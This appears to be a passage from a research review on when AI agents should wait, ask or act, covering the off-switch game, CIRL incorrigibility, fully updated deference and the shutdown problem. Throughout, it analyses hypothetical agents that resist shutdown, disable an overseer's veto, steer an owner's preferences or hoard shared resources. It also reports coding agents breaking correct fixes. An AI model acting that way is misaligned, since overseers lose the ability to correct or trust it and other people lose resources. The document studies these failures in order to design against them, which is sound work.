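In that case, objective uncertainty isn't what keeps the agent from acting. Armstrong's paperclip agent could be in the same position after observing X, since its utility has no upper limit. If its resources grow quickly enough, it will have a reason to keep gathering them even once it knows whether it wants to make paperclips or destroy them. (Like the power-seeking theorems, those about the delayed specification game don't cover unlimited growth.)

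### A test with a thousand objectives

Turner and colleagues used the game to test *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), a method for making agents more cautious. An AUP agent has an ordinary task, but it incurs a penalty whenever an action, compared with doing nothing, changes how well it could pursue other objectives. In this test, these objectives were 20 randomly generated reward functions.

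The agents moved around two *gridworlds*, small environments made of squares, and had to reach a goal in each. In Options, the agent could irreversibly push a crate into a corner on the way. In Damage, it could bump into a person pacing back and forth. The researchers compared the AUP agent with an agent that optimized only for reaching the goal. They let each agent act for ten steps, then calculated how well it would do if it then learned its true objective. The score also included the reward from the first ten steps, judged by the true objective.

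Neither agent knew which objectives the researchers would use. Out of 1,000 random objectives, the AUP agent scored higher on 780 in Options and 493 in Damage. Its median advantage was 10.27 in Options and −0.03 in Damage, so caution didn't typically help in Damage. Its average advantage in Damage was 1.22 because it did much better on a few objectives. The researchers don't know why the two worlds' results differ.

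Another test used an objective that rewarded the agent for reaching the goal and penalised it for moving the crate or bumping into the person. The AUP agent scored 472 higher in Options and 495 higher in Damage. Under the reverse objective, which rewarded the damage and penalised reaching the goal, the AUP agent scored only 2 and 20 lower, so it could still switch to the opposite objective with little loss.

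These results support the idea that a cautious agent is easier to correct, but they don't show that the AUP agent behaved as it did because it valued its options. AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, whereas the delayed specification game would reward gains. The researchers also tried a penalty that discouraged only gains and rewarded losses, and in both worlds the agent behaved exactly as it had under AUP for the first ten steps. The worlds were evidently too simple to distinguish an agent that keeps its options from one that avoids gaining new ones.

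### Keeping options without taking them from others

An agent that prepares for any objective may interfere with other people. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that receives extra reward for being able to carry out an unknown later task. Each possible task is to reach a particular state, and being n steps away from it is worth γⁿ. This setup is roughly a special case of the delayed specification game. If a person nearby is eating, the agent has a reason to take the food, because a later task might require it.

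Krakovna and colleagues prevent this by comparing the agent with an imaginary one that has done nothing since the start. If the real agent would need n steps to complete the later task and the imaginary agent would need n′, the real agent gets the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′. Had the agent done nothing, the person would have eaten the food and the task would have become impossible, so taking the food earns no extra reward. They prove that the agent never has a reason to interfere in this way if the environment has no chance events. In a gridworld test, the agent interfered only when the comparison was left out.

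The comparison also removes the reward for accumulating new abilities, because the agent gets no credit for being able to do more than it could have done by staying idle. But it gives the agent no reason to act, since doing nothing earns as much of the extra reward as any other policy. The agent therefore acts only when its present task makes acting worthwhile. The method also doesn't discourage accumulating by doing nothing, as when a fund grows by itself.

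### Starting work before the objective is clear

An agent that did nothing until it knew its whole objective would be of little use. As Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof point out in *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (2021), we would be unhappy with a household robot that had to learn how we wanted our walls painted before it would bake a cake.

AUP includes its penalty in the reward function, so it discourages any plan that would eventually close off an option. Krasheninnikov and colleagues instead apply the penalty only when the agent chooses its next action. The agent picks the action a with the highest value of

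Q(s, a) − λ × Impact(s, a),

where Q is the expected reward from taking the action and acting well afterwards, Impact is the average loss in the agent's ability to pursue the possible objectives, and λ is the weight of the penalty. An agent using this rule can begin a plan that will involve an irreversible step, and pause when it gets there.

The researchers tested the rule in a simulated kitchen. Flour can be made into dough or pasta, and dough can be made into cake or avocado toast, but no step can be reversed. The agent has two sources of information about what a person wants, which may conflict. For example, Alice might say she wants toast but usually choose cake. They compared seven ways of combining the sources into a distribution over reward functions.

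In one test, the first source rewarded only cake and the second only toast. The agent ought to make dough, which is useful for both, and then stop. With the two best methods, both designed by the researchers, the agent usually did this even when one source gave a much stronger reward than the other. Sometimes it did nothing, because the procedure for inferring rewards occasionally treated dough itself as bad.

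When both sources also slightly favoured pasta, the agent had to pause earlier in the recipe if it considered more possible objectives. If it assumed that one source was right about what to cook, it could rule out pasta and make dough. But Alice might want only pasta if each source could be wrong about any food separately, so in that case the agent had to leave the flour unused.

Too much uncertainty can also stop an agent from acting when its sources of information about the reward agree. In another test, both sources favoured cake. One method treated them as noisy measurements of the true reward and estimated the reward for cake at 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.71, which implies a 22% chance that cake is bad. The agent expected cake to be good but didn't bake one, because that would have made it less able to serve an objective that penalised cakes. With the other six methods, the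 agent baked the cake.

The agent in these tests had no way of getting more information, so once it paused it had no reason to start again. The rule doesn't account for this, because λ stays the same however likely an answer is. In the delayed specification game, Turner and colleagues show that the assistant's goal can be written as average reward minus a similar penalty for lost ability, weighted by p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of an answer at each step. The penalties aren't identical, but the comparison suggests that a λ of 1, the usual value in the kitchen tests, suits an agent with about a 50% chance of an answer at every step. If p were 2%, the weight would be about 0.02. An agent that lowered the weight as its estimate of p fell would eventually stop waiting and start baking.

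Designers would also have to train an agent to follow such a rule, and Turner and colleagues regard this as the larger problem. They describe how an agent should weigh its task against its options, but note that nobody knows how to reliably instil a chosen motivation in an AI system.

### Refining one's values

An agent may also be able to work out its objective by reflection. London and Mohseni model this as *value refinement*, in which the agent divides an act into more specific versions and evaluates each one. Suppose an agent values funding project A at 0.5. On reflection, it distinguishes between funding A in cities and funding it in villages, and finds that it values one at 0.6 and the other at 0.4. It can now choose the version worth 0.6 instead of settling for the average of 0.5.

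They prove that refining the act that currently looks best always has positive expected value if refinement is free and two conditions hold. First, the agent's present valuation of the act must equal the average valuation it expects to have after refining it, because an agent that expected to like the act more on reflection should already value it more. Second, the agent must see some chance that the more specific versions of the act will differ in value. The result follows because the better of two versions is never worth less than a weighted average of both, and is worth more whenever their values differ.

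This is stronger than Good's theorem, which allows free information to be worth nothing. If the conditions still hold after each refinement, another is worth making. London and Mohseni conclude that rational choice has two stages, "refine, then maximize". But an agent that can refine for free and always sees some chance of finding another difference will never reach the second stage.

They do give a stopping point for refinements that each have a fixed cost c. They assume that each refinement is expected to add less than the one before, and that these gains shrink towards zero. The agent should then continue as long as the next expected gain is at least c. If c is 0.01 and the gains start at 0.1 and halve each time, the agent should stop after four refinements. If the gains are instead 0.1, 0.1/2, 0.1/3 and so on, it should stop after ten.

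The argument here depends mostly on the assumption that gains shrink, which doesn't follow from the two conditions. Suppose each refinement divides the best act so far into two equally weighted versions, one worth 0.1 more and the other worth 0.1 less. Both conditions hold every time, but the gain is always 0.1. If each refinement also subtracts 0.01 from the agent's payoff, the agent should always refine once more, so it never acts. The same problem arises with the button whose reward rises by one unit per step.

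An upper limit on utility would keep the agent from refining its options forever. If no act could be worth more than 1 and the agent started with one worth 0.5, refinement could add at most 0.5. If each refinement also reduced utility by 0.01, the agent would make at most 50 on average, by the same argument used earlier to limit the number of looks at the evidence. Discounting would also lead the agent to act. If each refinement takes one step and γ is 0.99, the agent that gains 0.1 every time should act once its best option is worth 9.9, which takes 94 refinements from a start of 0.5. London and Mohseni leave to future work the question of how much reflection is enough when the utility lost by reflecting varies.

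Refinement can also shorten an agent's wait for someone else's answer, because an agent that is unsure how to weigh two values may find an act that is better by both. Suppose a doctor must choose between comforting a patient and giving a full prognosis. Comforting scores 0.8 for compassion and 0.3 for honesty, while the prognosis scores 0.4 and 0.6. The doctor then thinks of two ways to comfort the patient. Giving false assurances scores 0.7 and −0.1, while comforting the patient and answering every question truthfully scores 0.9 and 0.7. The truthful version is best by both standards, so the doctor can choose it without deciding how much each value matters. London and Mohseni show that refinement has some chance of resolving a dilemma in this way, provided the agent doesn't rule out such an act in advance.

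The holder of the fund might similarly discover a third project that yields 0.9 under either possible objective. Spending without an announcement would then be worth 0.9 instead of 0.5. At γ = 0.99, the agent should wait only if it has more than a 9.1% chance of learning its objective at the next step. With the Beta(1, 9) distribution, it would therefore stop waiting after one step without an announcement instead of 89.

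## Agents whose overseers can inform or stop them

In the delayed specification game, the human announces the true objective at a random time, regardless of what the assistant does. Real overseers usually speak up when an agent asks or when they notice a problem, and they may also switch the agent off. The agent can therefore affect when it learns its objective, what answer it gets and whether anyone can still stop it.

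### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a simple case. A robot has a plan that is worth U to a human. She can judge whether the plan is good for her, but the robot has only a probability distribution over U. The robot can switch itself off, carry out the plan without giving her a chance to object, or propose the plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Switching off is worth 0, and the robot's only aim is to do what is best for her.

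Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot, Rob, can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice agrees, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise Rob does nothing. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking without asking, because Alice's veto prevents an average loss of 8.

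Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always judges correctly, asking is never worse than the robot's other choices, and is strictly better when the robot is unsure whether the plan is good. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem, because the robot learns from her decision whether U is positive. A robot that already knows the plan is good learns nothing from her decision, and if she might veto the plan by mistake, the robot does better by disabling the switch.

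Now suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with some fixed probability. The table shows when Rob should still ask. The last row is Neth's example of a robot that is already confident.

| Possible value of the booking | Booking at once | Asking, if Alice is never wrong | Highest error rate at which asking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 30 | 10 | 11.25 | 10% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

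Asking is also less worthwhile when the answer is slow. At γ = 0.99, Rob should wait up to 58 steps for a reliable answer in the first case, but only one step in the last. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) includes this kind of loss by subtracting a penalty from the value of deferring to the human.

If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from asking is

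σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the chance that the human allows a plan worth U, and E[π′(U)] measures how strongly her decision depends on the plan's value. Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. Suppose lightning had a 10% chance of stopping a plan worth 10 on average. The first term would be zero, because the chance of a strike doesn't depend on the plan's value, and the robot would lose 1 by leaving itself exposed. So the robot has reason to protect itself from lightning but not from a well-informed human.

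At the other extreme, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge its driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

Designers could make a robot more willing to ask by making it more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but it would then be less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, this loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

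### Listening without obeying

Neth points out that deferring differs from learning. Suppose Rob is in the last row of the table and Alice is wrong 2% of the time. Deferring is worth 39.7, slightly less than the 40 from booking at once. If Rob could instead hear her answer and then decide for itself, Alice would no longer have a veto, and Rob would book even if she said no. Her refusal would have only a 16% chance of being a mistake, but a booking she likes is worth 45 on average, while one she dislikes loses only 5. Good's theorem still holds, since listening does Rob no harm.

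An agent may be right to ignore its overseer. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Smitha Milli and colleagues found that an agent that works out an imperfectly rational person's underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows literal instructions. Neth replies that this is reassuring only if the agent's initial beliefs are reasonable. Designers make the agent uncertain because they can't specify human preferences correctly, and specifying the right probability distribution over those preferences is presumably just as hard. A confident agent with poor initial beliefs might, without asking anyone, permanently turn the sky orange to stop climate change.

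An agent may also avoid listening to its overseers. Neth argues that real agents may not meet the conditions of Good's theorem, because exact updating is often too hard to compute and designers may want agents that are especially averse to the worst outcomes. Such agents can prefer not to hear evidence that might mislead them.

### Russell's case for uncertain machines

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues against giving machines fixed objectives, because people can rarely state their objectives completely and correctly outside artificial settings such as board games. A capable machine with the wrong fixed objective will treat human interference as an obstacle. Russell would instead build machines that pursue human preferences, start out uncertain about them and treat human behaviour as evidence of what they are. The aim of satisfying those preferences gives such a machine a reason both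 to help people and to let them correct it. Greater intelligence doesn't by itself weaken this reason, but it could help a machine get around a restriction that conflicts with its goals.

This case can hold even when people are imperfect judges. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of being worth 50 and a 10% chance of being worth −200. Acting at once is worth 25 on average. Asking is better even if the human's answers are wrong 30% of the time, because her veto would often prevent a large loss. A machine that assigns some probability to causing serious harm therefore has good reason to ask. In Neth's example, Rob stops asking when it expects a mistake to do little damage.

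The remaining danger is harm that the agent doesn't recognise as possible. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In it, a machine learns a person's reward function while helping them.) An agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which value the risky action has and can advise the agent. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the agent sees the −50 as 54. A faulty agent always takes the risky action, because it expects at least 2 from it whatever the human says. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of all cases. Even if the agent makes the best choice in every other case, the human loses 1.05 on average.

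A shutdown button doesn't help if a faulty agent decides whether to obey it. If the designers hard-code the agent to obey, the human can order the safe action and shut the agent down if it begins the risky one. This policy is worth 0.9. But the faulty agent may then look for a way around the button.

Carey considers rewarding the agent for shutting down. If the reward is large, even a working agent shuts down when it should be helping. If the reward exactly equals what the agent would have got by continuing, the outcome depends on small details. The agent lets people press the shutdown button if avoiding it takes a little effort, but avoids the button if it can use the button's parts for something else. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify, that works even if the rest of the program contains serious errors, and that the agent has no incentive to remove.

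### Fully updated deference

In his essay *Problem of fully updated deference*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that even if the overseers make no mistakes, an agent that can learn what they know may prefer to learn it and then act without them.

Suppose the owners of the fund know whether A or B is the right project, but are less skilled than the agent. If they shut it down and spend the money themselves, the fund yields 0.8. If the agent could only spend at once or accept shutdown, it would accept shutdown, since spending at once is worth only 0.5. But it could also keep running and watch the owners until it is 95% sure which project they want. At γ = 0.99, this is better than shutdown if reaching that confidence takes no more than 17 steps. In that case, the chance to learn more before spending gives the agent a reason both to put off spending and to resist shutdown.

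Once the agent has learned all it can, it no longer has a reason to defer. If no evidence could settle the remaining uncertainty, it averages over the possibilities and behaves as if it had a fixed objective. The agent can foresee this, so Yudkowsky's essay concludes that the prospect of learning later can make it resist shutdown now.

If the agent ends up with the right objective, the owners may be better off, because the agent spends their money more skilfully on the project they wanted. The danger is that it becomes confident of the wrong objective. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. Such an AI might accept correction about the colour, but if its initial beliefs rule out every objective except paperclips, no protest will make it reconsider making them.

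According to a comment in a LessWrong discussion of the problem, many researchers hoped that an agent's willingness to accept correction would protect people if nobody could design a reliable way for it to learn human values. Uncertainty can't provide that protection, because once the agent has all the evidence, the result depends on its learning method being right.

Russell's argument is therefore most convincing while the agent can get information from its overseers' decisions that it can't get elsewhere. In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, use those sources to learn what it needs, and then decide whether to act.

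### What the agent does while it waits

Asking uses up the overseers' time. If the time Alice spends answering a question is worth 1, Rob should ask when her veto is worth 8 but not when it is worth 0.5. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people can't approve every step of a long task. It recommends that agents pause for human decisions at set points, based on how risky, reversible and sensitive the next action is. This reserves the overseers' attention for acts where option value is likely to be large.

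While the agent waits for its overseer's answer, it can stay idle, which is safest when nothing gets worse in the meantime. It can also do work that will be useful whatever the answer is, as the kitchen agent did when it made dough before it knew which food to bake.

Gathering resources is another kind of preparation, but the agent may take them from the people it is supposed to help. Suppose an assistant is waiting for instructions and could reserve the town's only truck. There is a 20% chance that it will need the truck, and having it ready would then be worth 10. Reserving it causes everyone else a loss of 3. The expected benefit is only 2, so the assistant should not reserve the truck. If it underestimates the loss to others as 1, it will.

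The agent competes with other people in this way when they need the same limited resource. An agent that correctly weighs what others lose will take the resource only if the expected benefit exceeds that loss. But an agent that doesn't yet know its objective may not know how much people value what it takes. The off-switch game doesn't by itself prevent the agent from taking the resource, because an overseer who can veto the final plan may never have approved the preparations. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) notes that the off-switch game covers only a single decision. Russell expects uncertain machines to avoid changing things whose value they don't know, and to take actions that widen people's choices. By that standard, the assistant should help keep the truck available to everyone.

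An agent can also influence the answer. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that an agent that updates its values is selecting its future values. Suppose the fund would yield 1 if the owner wanted project A and the agent funded it, but 0.6 if she wanted B and the agent funded that. Each preference is equally likely, so an honest answer is worth 0.8 on average. If the agent judges its success by what she finally says she wants, it gains 0.2 by talking her into A. If it judges success by what she would have wanted without its influence, persuading her is worth 0.5, because half the time it funds the wrong project. Russell also worries that machines may gradually change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

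The agent may also affect when the owner answers. Suppose its fund is growing so fast that the agent calculates it should always wait to spend. If the owner's answer comes with an order to spend the money immediately, the agent has a reason to put off asking. It would still welcome the information if it could keep the fund invested afterward.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that giving an overseer strictly better information can make an agent defer less often under the best joint policy, even when both want the same result. In its example, an assistant is about to run a program that may not be compatible with the user's operating system. The assistant knows what kind of program it is, while the user has information about the system. An overseer's answers can reveal more about one thing while becoming less useful for the decision as a whole. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt's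 *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent will respect shutdown under four conditions, including that the agent knows what the human has observed and that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

### Patience and the price of staying on

An agent can use what it gathers only if it keeps running. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley studies what agents will give up to influence whether people shut them down. Under fairly mild conditions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent that prefers the button to be pressed will try to make that happen.

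Another of Thornley's theorems suggests that useful agents will usually have one preference or the other. For example, an agent might discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. A short run can be paired with a long one in 36 ways. If the agent can rank all outcomes consistently, it can lack a preference in at most six of these pairs.

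The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up to prevent shutdown. Thornley shows that if it would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 now, it would also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101.

An agent that expects to run for a long time can be willing to give up a great deal to avoid shutdown. If it discovers 100 facts per step, avoiding a permanent shutdown at the next step is worth 100γ/(1 − γ) facts now, which is 900 facts at γ = 0.9 and 9,900 at γ = 0.99. If the agent has a fund with a growth factor above 1, the value of continuing has no upper limit, so the agent would accept any finite loss of utility to avoid shutdown.

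A more impatient agent would give up less now for later gains. At a discount factor of γ = 0.4, it would no longer give up 50 facts now for 101 at the next step. But it would be a poor researcher, because it would refuse almost any project that took time to produce results. Thornley doubts that training the agent to dislike interfering with the button would be enough. The agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference it was trained against, such as blocking access to the button, and still mislead its overseers or get another agent to interfere. Its dislike might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually large gain.

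Uncertainty about the objective gives some protection against this result. Thornley's theorem about preventing a press assumes that interfering changes only the chance of a press, not what follows if nobody presses. In Rob's case, interfering also changes what the booking is worth. It is worth 30 on average if Alice could have vetoed it but didn't, and only 10 if Rob has disabled her veto. The protection disappears when Rob has nothing more to learn from Alice, as Yudkowsky's argument implies.

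### Design limits on delay

Designers can also limit delay directly. The table compares five ways to do so.

| Limit | Reason for delay it removes | Reason for delay it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline with a default act | Any expected gain from waiting past the deadline | Gains from waiting until the deadline |
| Finite horizon | Benefits after the horizon, including those left to later selves | Learning and growth before the horizon |
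| Resource budget | Growth beyond the budget | Waiting for information |
| Impact penalty | Gathering power or options in advance | Reluctance to act irreversibly |
| Charge for delay | Information worth less than the charge | Growth that outpaces the charge |

A deadline can make the agent act too early. For the fund without growth, with γ = 0.99 and a 2% chance per step that the agent learns its objective, waiting as long as necessary is worth 0.66. If the agent must spend by step 50, its plan is worth 0.63 and it has an 18% chance of funding the wrong project. A deadline at step 10 lowers the value to 0.54 and raises the chance of a mistake to 41%. But if the agent will never learn its objective, the plan with a deadline at step 50 is still worth 0.30, while waiting forever yields nothing. If the agent has no answer by the deadline, it could also return the money to its owners by default,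 which avoids a blind guess if they can use it.

An agent with a finite horizon gives no weight to anything after a certain date. If it discovers 100 facts per step and has ten steps left, it will give up at most 1,000 facts to avoid shutdown. However, it will ignore any damage its actions cause after the horizon. It may also fail to act at all. If a hospital takes 20 steps to build and the horizon is ten steps away, paying for the hospital has no value to the agent.

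Resource budgets work best when the agent is waiting because its resources are growing. Suppose the fund grows by 5% per step with a 2% hazard and γ = 0.99, but the agent may hold no more than ten times the original amount. The agent should then spend after about 47 steps, whereas without the limit it would always do better by waiting longer. If it still has only a 2% chance per step of learning its objective, it will guess which project to choose when it spends. A budget can also be too small for the task, and it has little effect if the agent can store resources with other agents.

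Impact penalties discourage gathering power but can prolong waiting. Suppose the agent holding the fund follows the rule from the kitchen tests, with a penalty of λ times its average loss of ability. Spending the fund on A is worth 0.5 but leaves the agent unable to serve B, an average loss of 0.5 across the two objectives. Waiting one step is worth 0.495 and incurs no penalty, so the agent waits if λ is above 0.01. It faces the same comparison at every later step, so it never spends the money if nobody is going to tell it the objective.

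A fixed charge for delay ends a search for information of limited value, but a growing fund eventually gains more per step than the charge takes away. A charge proportional to the fund works better. With the same growth and hazard as before, a 2% charge per step lowers the growth factor from 1.019 to just under 1. The agent will still wait for an answer that has a 2% chance of arriving at each step, and then spend the money. A 5% charge makes it spend at once, with an even chance of choosing the wrong project. The right charge depends on how fast the fund grows and how soon an answer is likely, which the designers may not know.

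Penalizing an agent for time spent waiting for people also weakens their veto. If asking Alice carries a penalty of 1, the confident Rob in the last row of the hotel table will book without asking, even if she is never wrong. Designers could exempt this time from the penalty, but an agent that gains by waiting would then have a reason to keep asking questions whose answers it doesn't need.

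## Telling justified waiting from open-ended accumulation

Penalizing delay can make a hoarding agent spend its fund, but it can also make an agent guess when it should have waited for an answer. So overseers need to know why an agent is waiting, but often they can see only that it still holds its fund. To find out more, they can compare the loss from delay with the most that information could be worth, check whether the agent could still use what it is gathering, change the conditions and watch how it responds, or tell it everything it might be waiting to learn.

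### Comparing the cost with the stakes

For the first test, the overseer estimates the stakes and the cost of each look, then uses them to calculate the limit derived earlier. For the fund, the limit is an average of 50 looks at 0.01 each. Because it applies to an average, one long search doesn't prove that the agent has another motive. But an agent within this limit can reach 500 looks in at most a tenth of its searches, since otherwise those searches alone would push the average above 50. An overseer who knows how good the reports are can be much stricter, because the best rule for the fund very rarely needs more than 20 looks.

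The test is unfair if the overseer relies on facts that the agent doesn't have. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) measured how long coding agents keep working after they have solved a problem. They used SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which an agent repairs a software fault from a written description. They saved the code after every step and later ran the benchmark's tests, which the agents never saw, on each saved version. When the open model Qwen3-Coder succeeded on the Python tasks, it typically had a correct fix by step 30 but didn't stop until step 48. In the main experiments, 35% to 60% of the steps in a typical successful run came after the first correct fix. The agents spent most of those steps testing the code and inspecting files.

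Qwen3-Coder had good reason to check its work, even if those steps look wasted in hindsight, because it solved only 44% of the Python tasks and its first attempt was correct on only about 36% of them. But across all the settings, agents that had reached a correct fix went on to break it and submit faulty code in 1% to 8% of runs. A fair test would weigh the extra steps and the risk of breaking a correct fix against how often checking turns a wrong fix into a right one.

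The comparison also misses an agent that can hold its fund for free or whose stakes keep growing, because no fixed limit then applies.

### Could more information change the choice?

For the second test, the overseer can ask a copy of the agent what it would do if it had to act now, then ask again after showing it each series of results the agent could still obtain. If the copy always makes the same choice, the agent has no reason to keep looking.

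*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) tested whether five language models would pay for a test before relying on an imperfect partner. Skipping the test was the best choice in 32 of the 74 scenarios. In one of these, the fee was 0.30, but the test reduced the other expected costs by only about 0.05. Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test in 29 of the 32 scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 21 and GPT-6 Luna in 13. These four models seldom skipped a worthwhile test; Haiku did so most often, in 8 of the other 42 scenarios. They therefore erred more often by testing too much than too little. The fifth model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the best choice in all 74 scenarios.

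Agents also gather information they already have. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents wastefully retrieving the same code again, writing nearly identical scripts, and rerunning tests without having changed the code. In each of four setups, at least one of these habits appeared in at least 79% of tasks, and together they accounted for 7% to 23% of the average task's cost. In *Sophrosyne* (2026), agents answering questions from a database made up to 65% more calls to inspect tables than the correct queries needed. Some of that excess is reasonable, since an agent may have to inspect a table to learn that it is irrelevant.

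Gathering information can also lower an agent's chance of success. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested models on stories in which the agent can travel back in time and change an event, but can't change anything it has already read about. In one story, a dance can go ahead only if somebody loaded a dragon's head onto a van. An agent that doesn't look at a photo of the hall is certain to succeed, because it can go back and load the head itself. If it looks at the photo first, its chance of success falls to 30%, because the photo will probably show that the head stayed behind. Across 30 stories with a trap like this, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the harmful record in 56% of attempts, GPT-6 Luna in 39%, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28% and DeepSeek Flash in 4%. A general warning under every record reduced the rate to 6% or less for Sonnet, Luna and Haiku, so these models could evidently work out the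 danger but often didn't do so unprompted.

An overseer might also look for signs inside the model that its behaviour has settled. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, ran a model ten times on each question and compared its internal activity across runs at the same step. The more similar the activity was at the fourth step, the less the runs varied in length (a correlation of −0.35). Much of this link arose because similar runs had read similar evidence. Runs on questions the model consistently got wrong looked about as settled as runs on those it got right. Such a signal could suggest that more searching won't change what the agent does, but not that the agent has learned enough.

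### How much could the agent need?

An agent that is preparing for a task should stop gathering resources when it has enough. Suppose an assistant will need between one and ten trucks, with each number equally likely. Each reserved truck that it ends up needing is worth 10, and each truck it reserves causes other people a loss of 3. The assistant has a 30% chance of needing at least eight trucks, so the expected benefit of reserving an eighth is 3. This only equals the loss to other people, so the assistant gains nothing by going beyond seven. An assistant that reserves ten is probably giving too little weight to other people's losses, and one that reserves twelve has more than it could need.

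Experiments can measure what an agent needs. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) compared agents with different numbers of tools for reading data on 67 retail tasks. The agent completed 44 tasks with all seven tools, 42 or 43 with an average of about four selected by either of two learned rules, and only 14 with too few. An agent that asked for all seven would be taking more than it needed. But having too few tools reduced performance so much more than having too many that a cautious agent, unsure which tools mattered, might sensibly ask for them all.

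This test doesn't work for a goal without an upper limit. A famine relief fund can always use more money, so no amount is more than it could need.

### Changing the conditions

The overseer can learn more by intervening, for example by changing the deadline. Suppose the agent has a 2% chance per step of learning its objective and must spend the fund by a deadline. If it is waiting to learn its objective, it will wait 32 steps on average with a deadline at step 50, and 43 with a deadline at step 100. If it is waiting because the fund is growing fast enough, it will wait until the deadline in both cases. A few runs can distinguish these explanations. An agent waiting to learn its objective has a 13% chance of reaching step 100 without learning it, and about a 1 in 430 chance of doing so in three runs in a row.

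The table gives predictions for an agent that is already waiting when the overseer makes a change. "Information" includes information about the agent's own objective.

| Cause of delay | Later deadline | Higher cost of delay | Growth stops | Answer becomes very unlikely | Everything revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for information | Waits somewhat longer on average | Acts on weaker evidence | May act sooner | Acts now | Acts now |
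| Growing resources | Waits until the new deadline | Acts now if the cost outweighs growth | Acts now | No change | Keeps waiting |
| Trust in a later self | May wait until the new deadline | Acts now | No change | No change | May keep waiting |
| Present bias | Waits until the new deadline | Acts now if the cost outweighs the bias | No change | No change | Keeps waiting |
| Valuing resources for themselves | Holds them until the new deadline | Acts now if the cost outweighs the pleasure of holding | Usually keeps holding | No change | Usually keeps holding |

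An agent with a growing fund and one that likes having money respond the same way to most of these changes. The overseer can tell them apart by stopping the growth, because only the first then has a reason to spend. The overseer can test for present bias by offering to bind the agent to act at the next step. A biased agent already intends to act then, so it should accept, whereas an agent whose fund is growing fast enough to justify waiting longer should refuse.

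Real agents may have several reasons to wait, so removing one may have no visible effect. The wording of a change can also affect behaviour independently of its content. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave language models repeated choices between labelled options. The models explored less when the labels hinted at which option was better, and much more when rewards were negative than when equivalent rewards were positive. An overseer who describes a penalty as a loss might therefore prolong the search it was meant to shorten. Repeating each change in several wordings would help rule this out.

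### A search tool that stops working

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) checked whether agents found information useful and also changed the agents' deadline. Agents could take eight actions to answer questions with a search tool. For some questions, the tool returned only passages about unrelated topics. To avoid influencing each agent, the researchers asked a copy of it whether the latest result was useful.

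The agents called the failed results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one. When forced to answer, it got 114 right.

To find out what made agents stop, the researchers compared decisions at the same step. An agent that stops because the tool seems broken should be more likely to answer if every result so far has been useless than if at least one has been useful. An agent that stops at a fixed time should be equally likely to answer in either case. None of the four open models was more likely to answer after only useless results when left to itself.

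The researchers then told the agents how many actions they had, and later doubled the number. The smaller models answered on the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and made about twice as many searches when the tool had failed, without getting more answers right. An agent would behave this way if the deadline, rather than the evidence, made it stop. Waiting wasn't necessarily irrational while searches carried no penalty, because the tool might have recovered. But the smaller models still waited for the deadline when the instructions set a penalty of 0.05 for each search and a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

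An outside program that made the agent answer after five useless results in a row improved the average success of all four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. With the program, agents also stopped at the same point when the researchers doubled the number of actions. Without it, Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that partly followed the evidence.

The same experiment also produced the opposite error of stopping too early, which can be as unresponsive to evidence as never stopping. With its reasoning mode on, the model Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of the questions for which the tool never worked, compared with 11% with the mode off. When the tool would have recovered after two failures, the model answered before seeing any genuine result on 47% of questions.

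### Revealing everything

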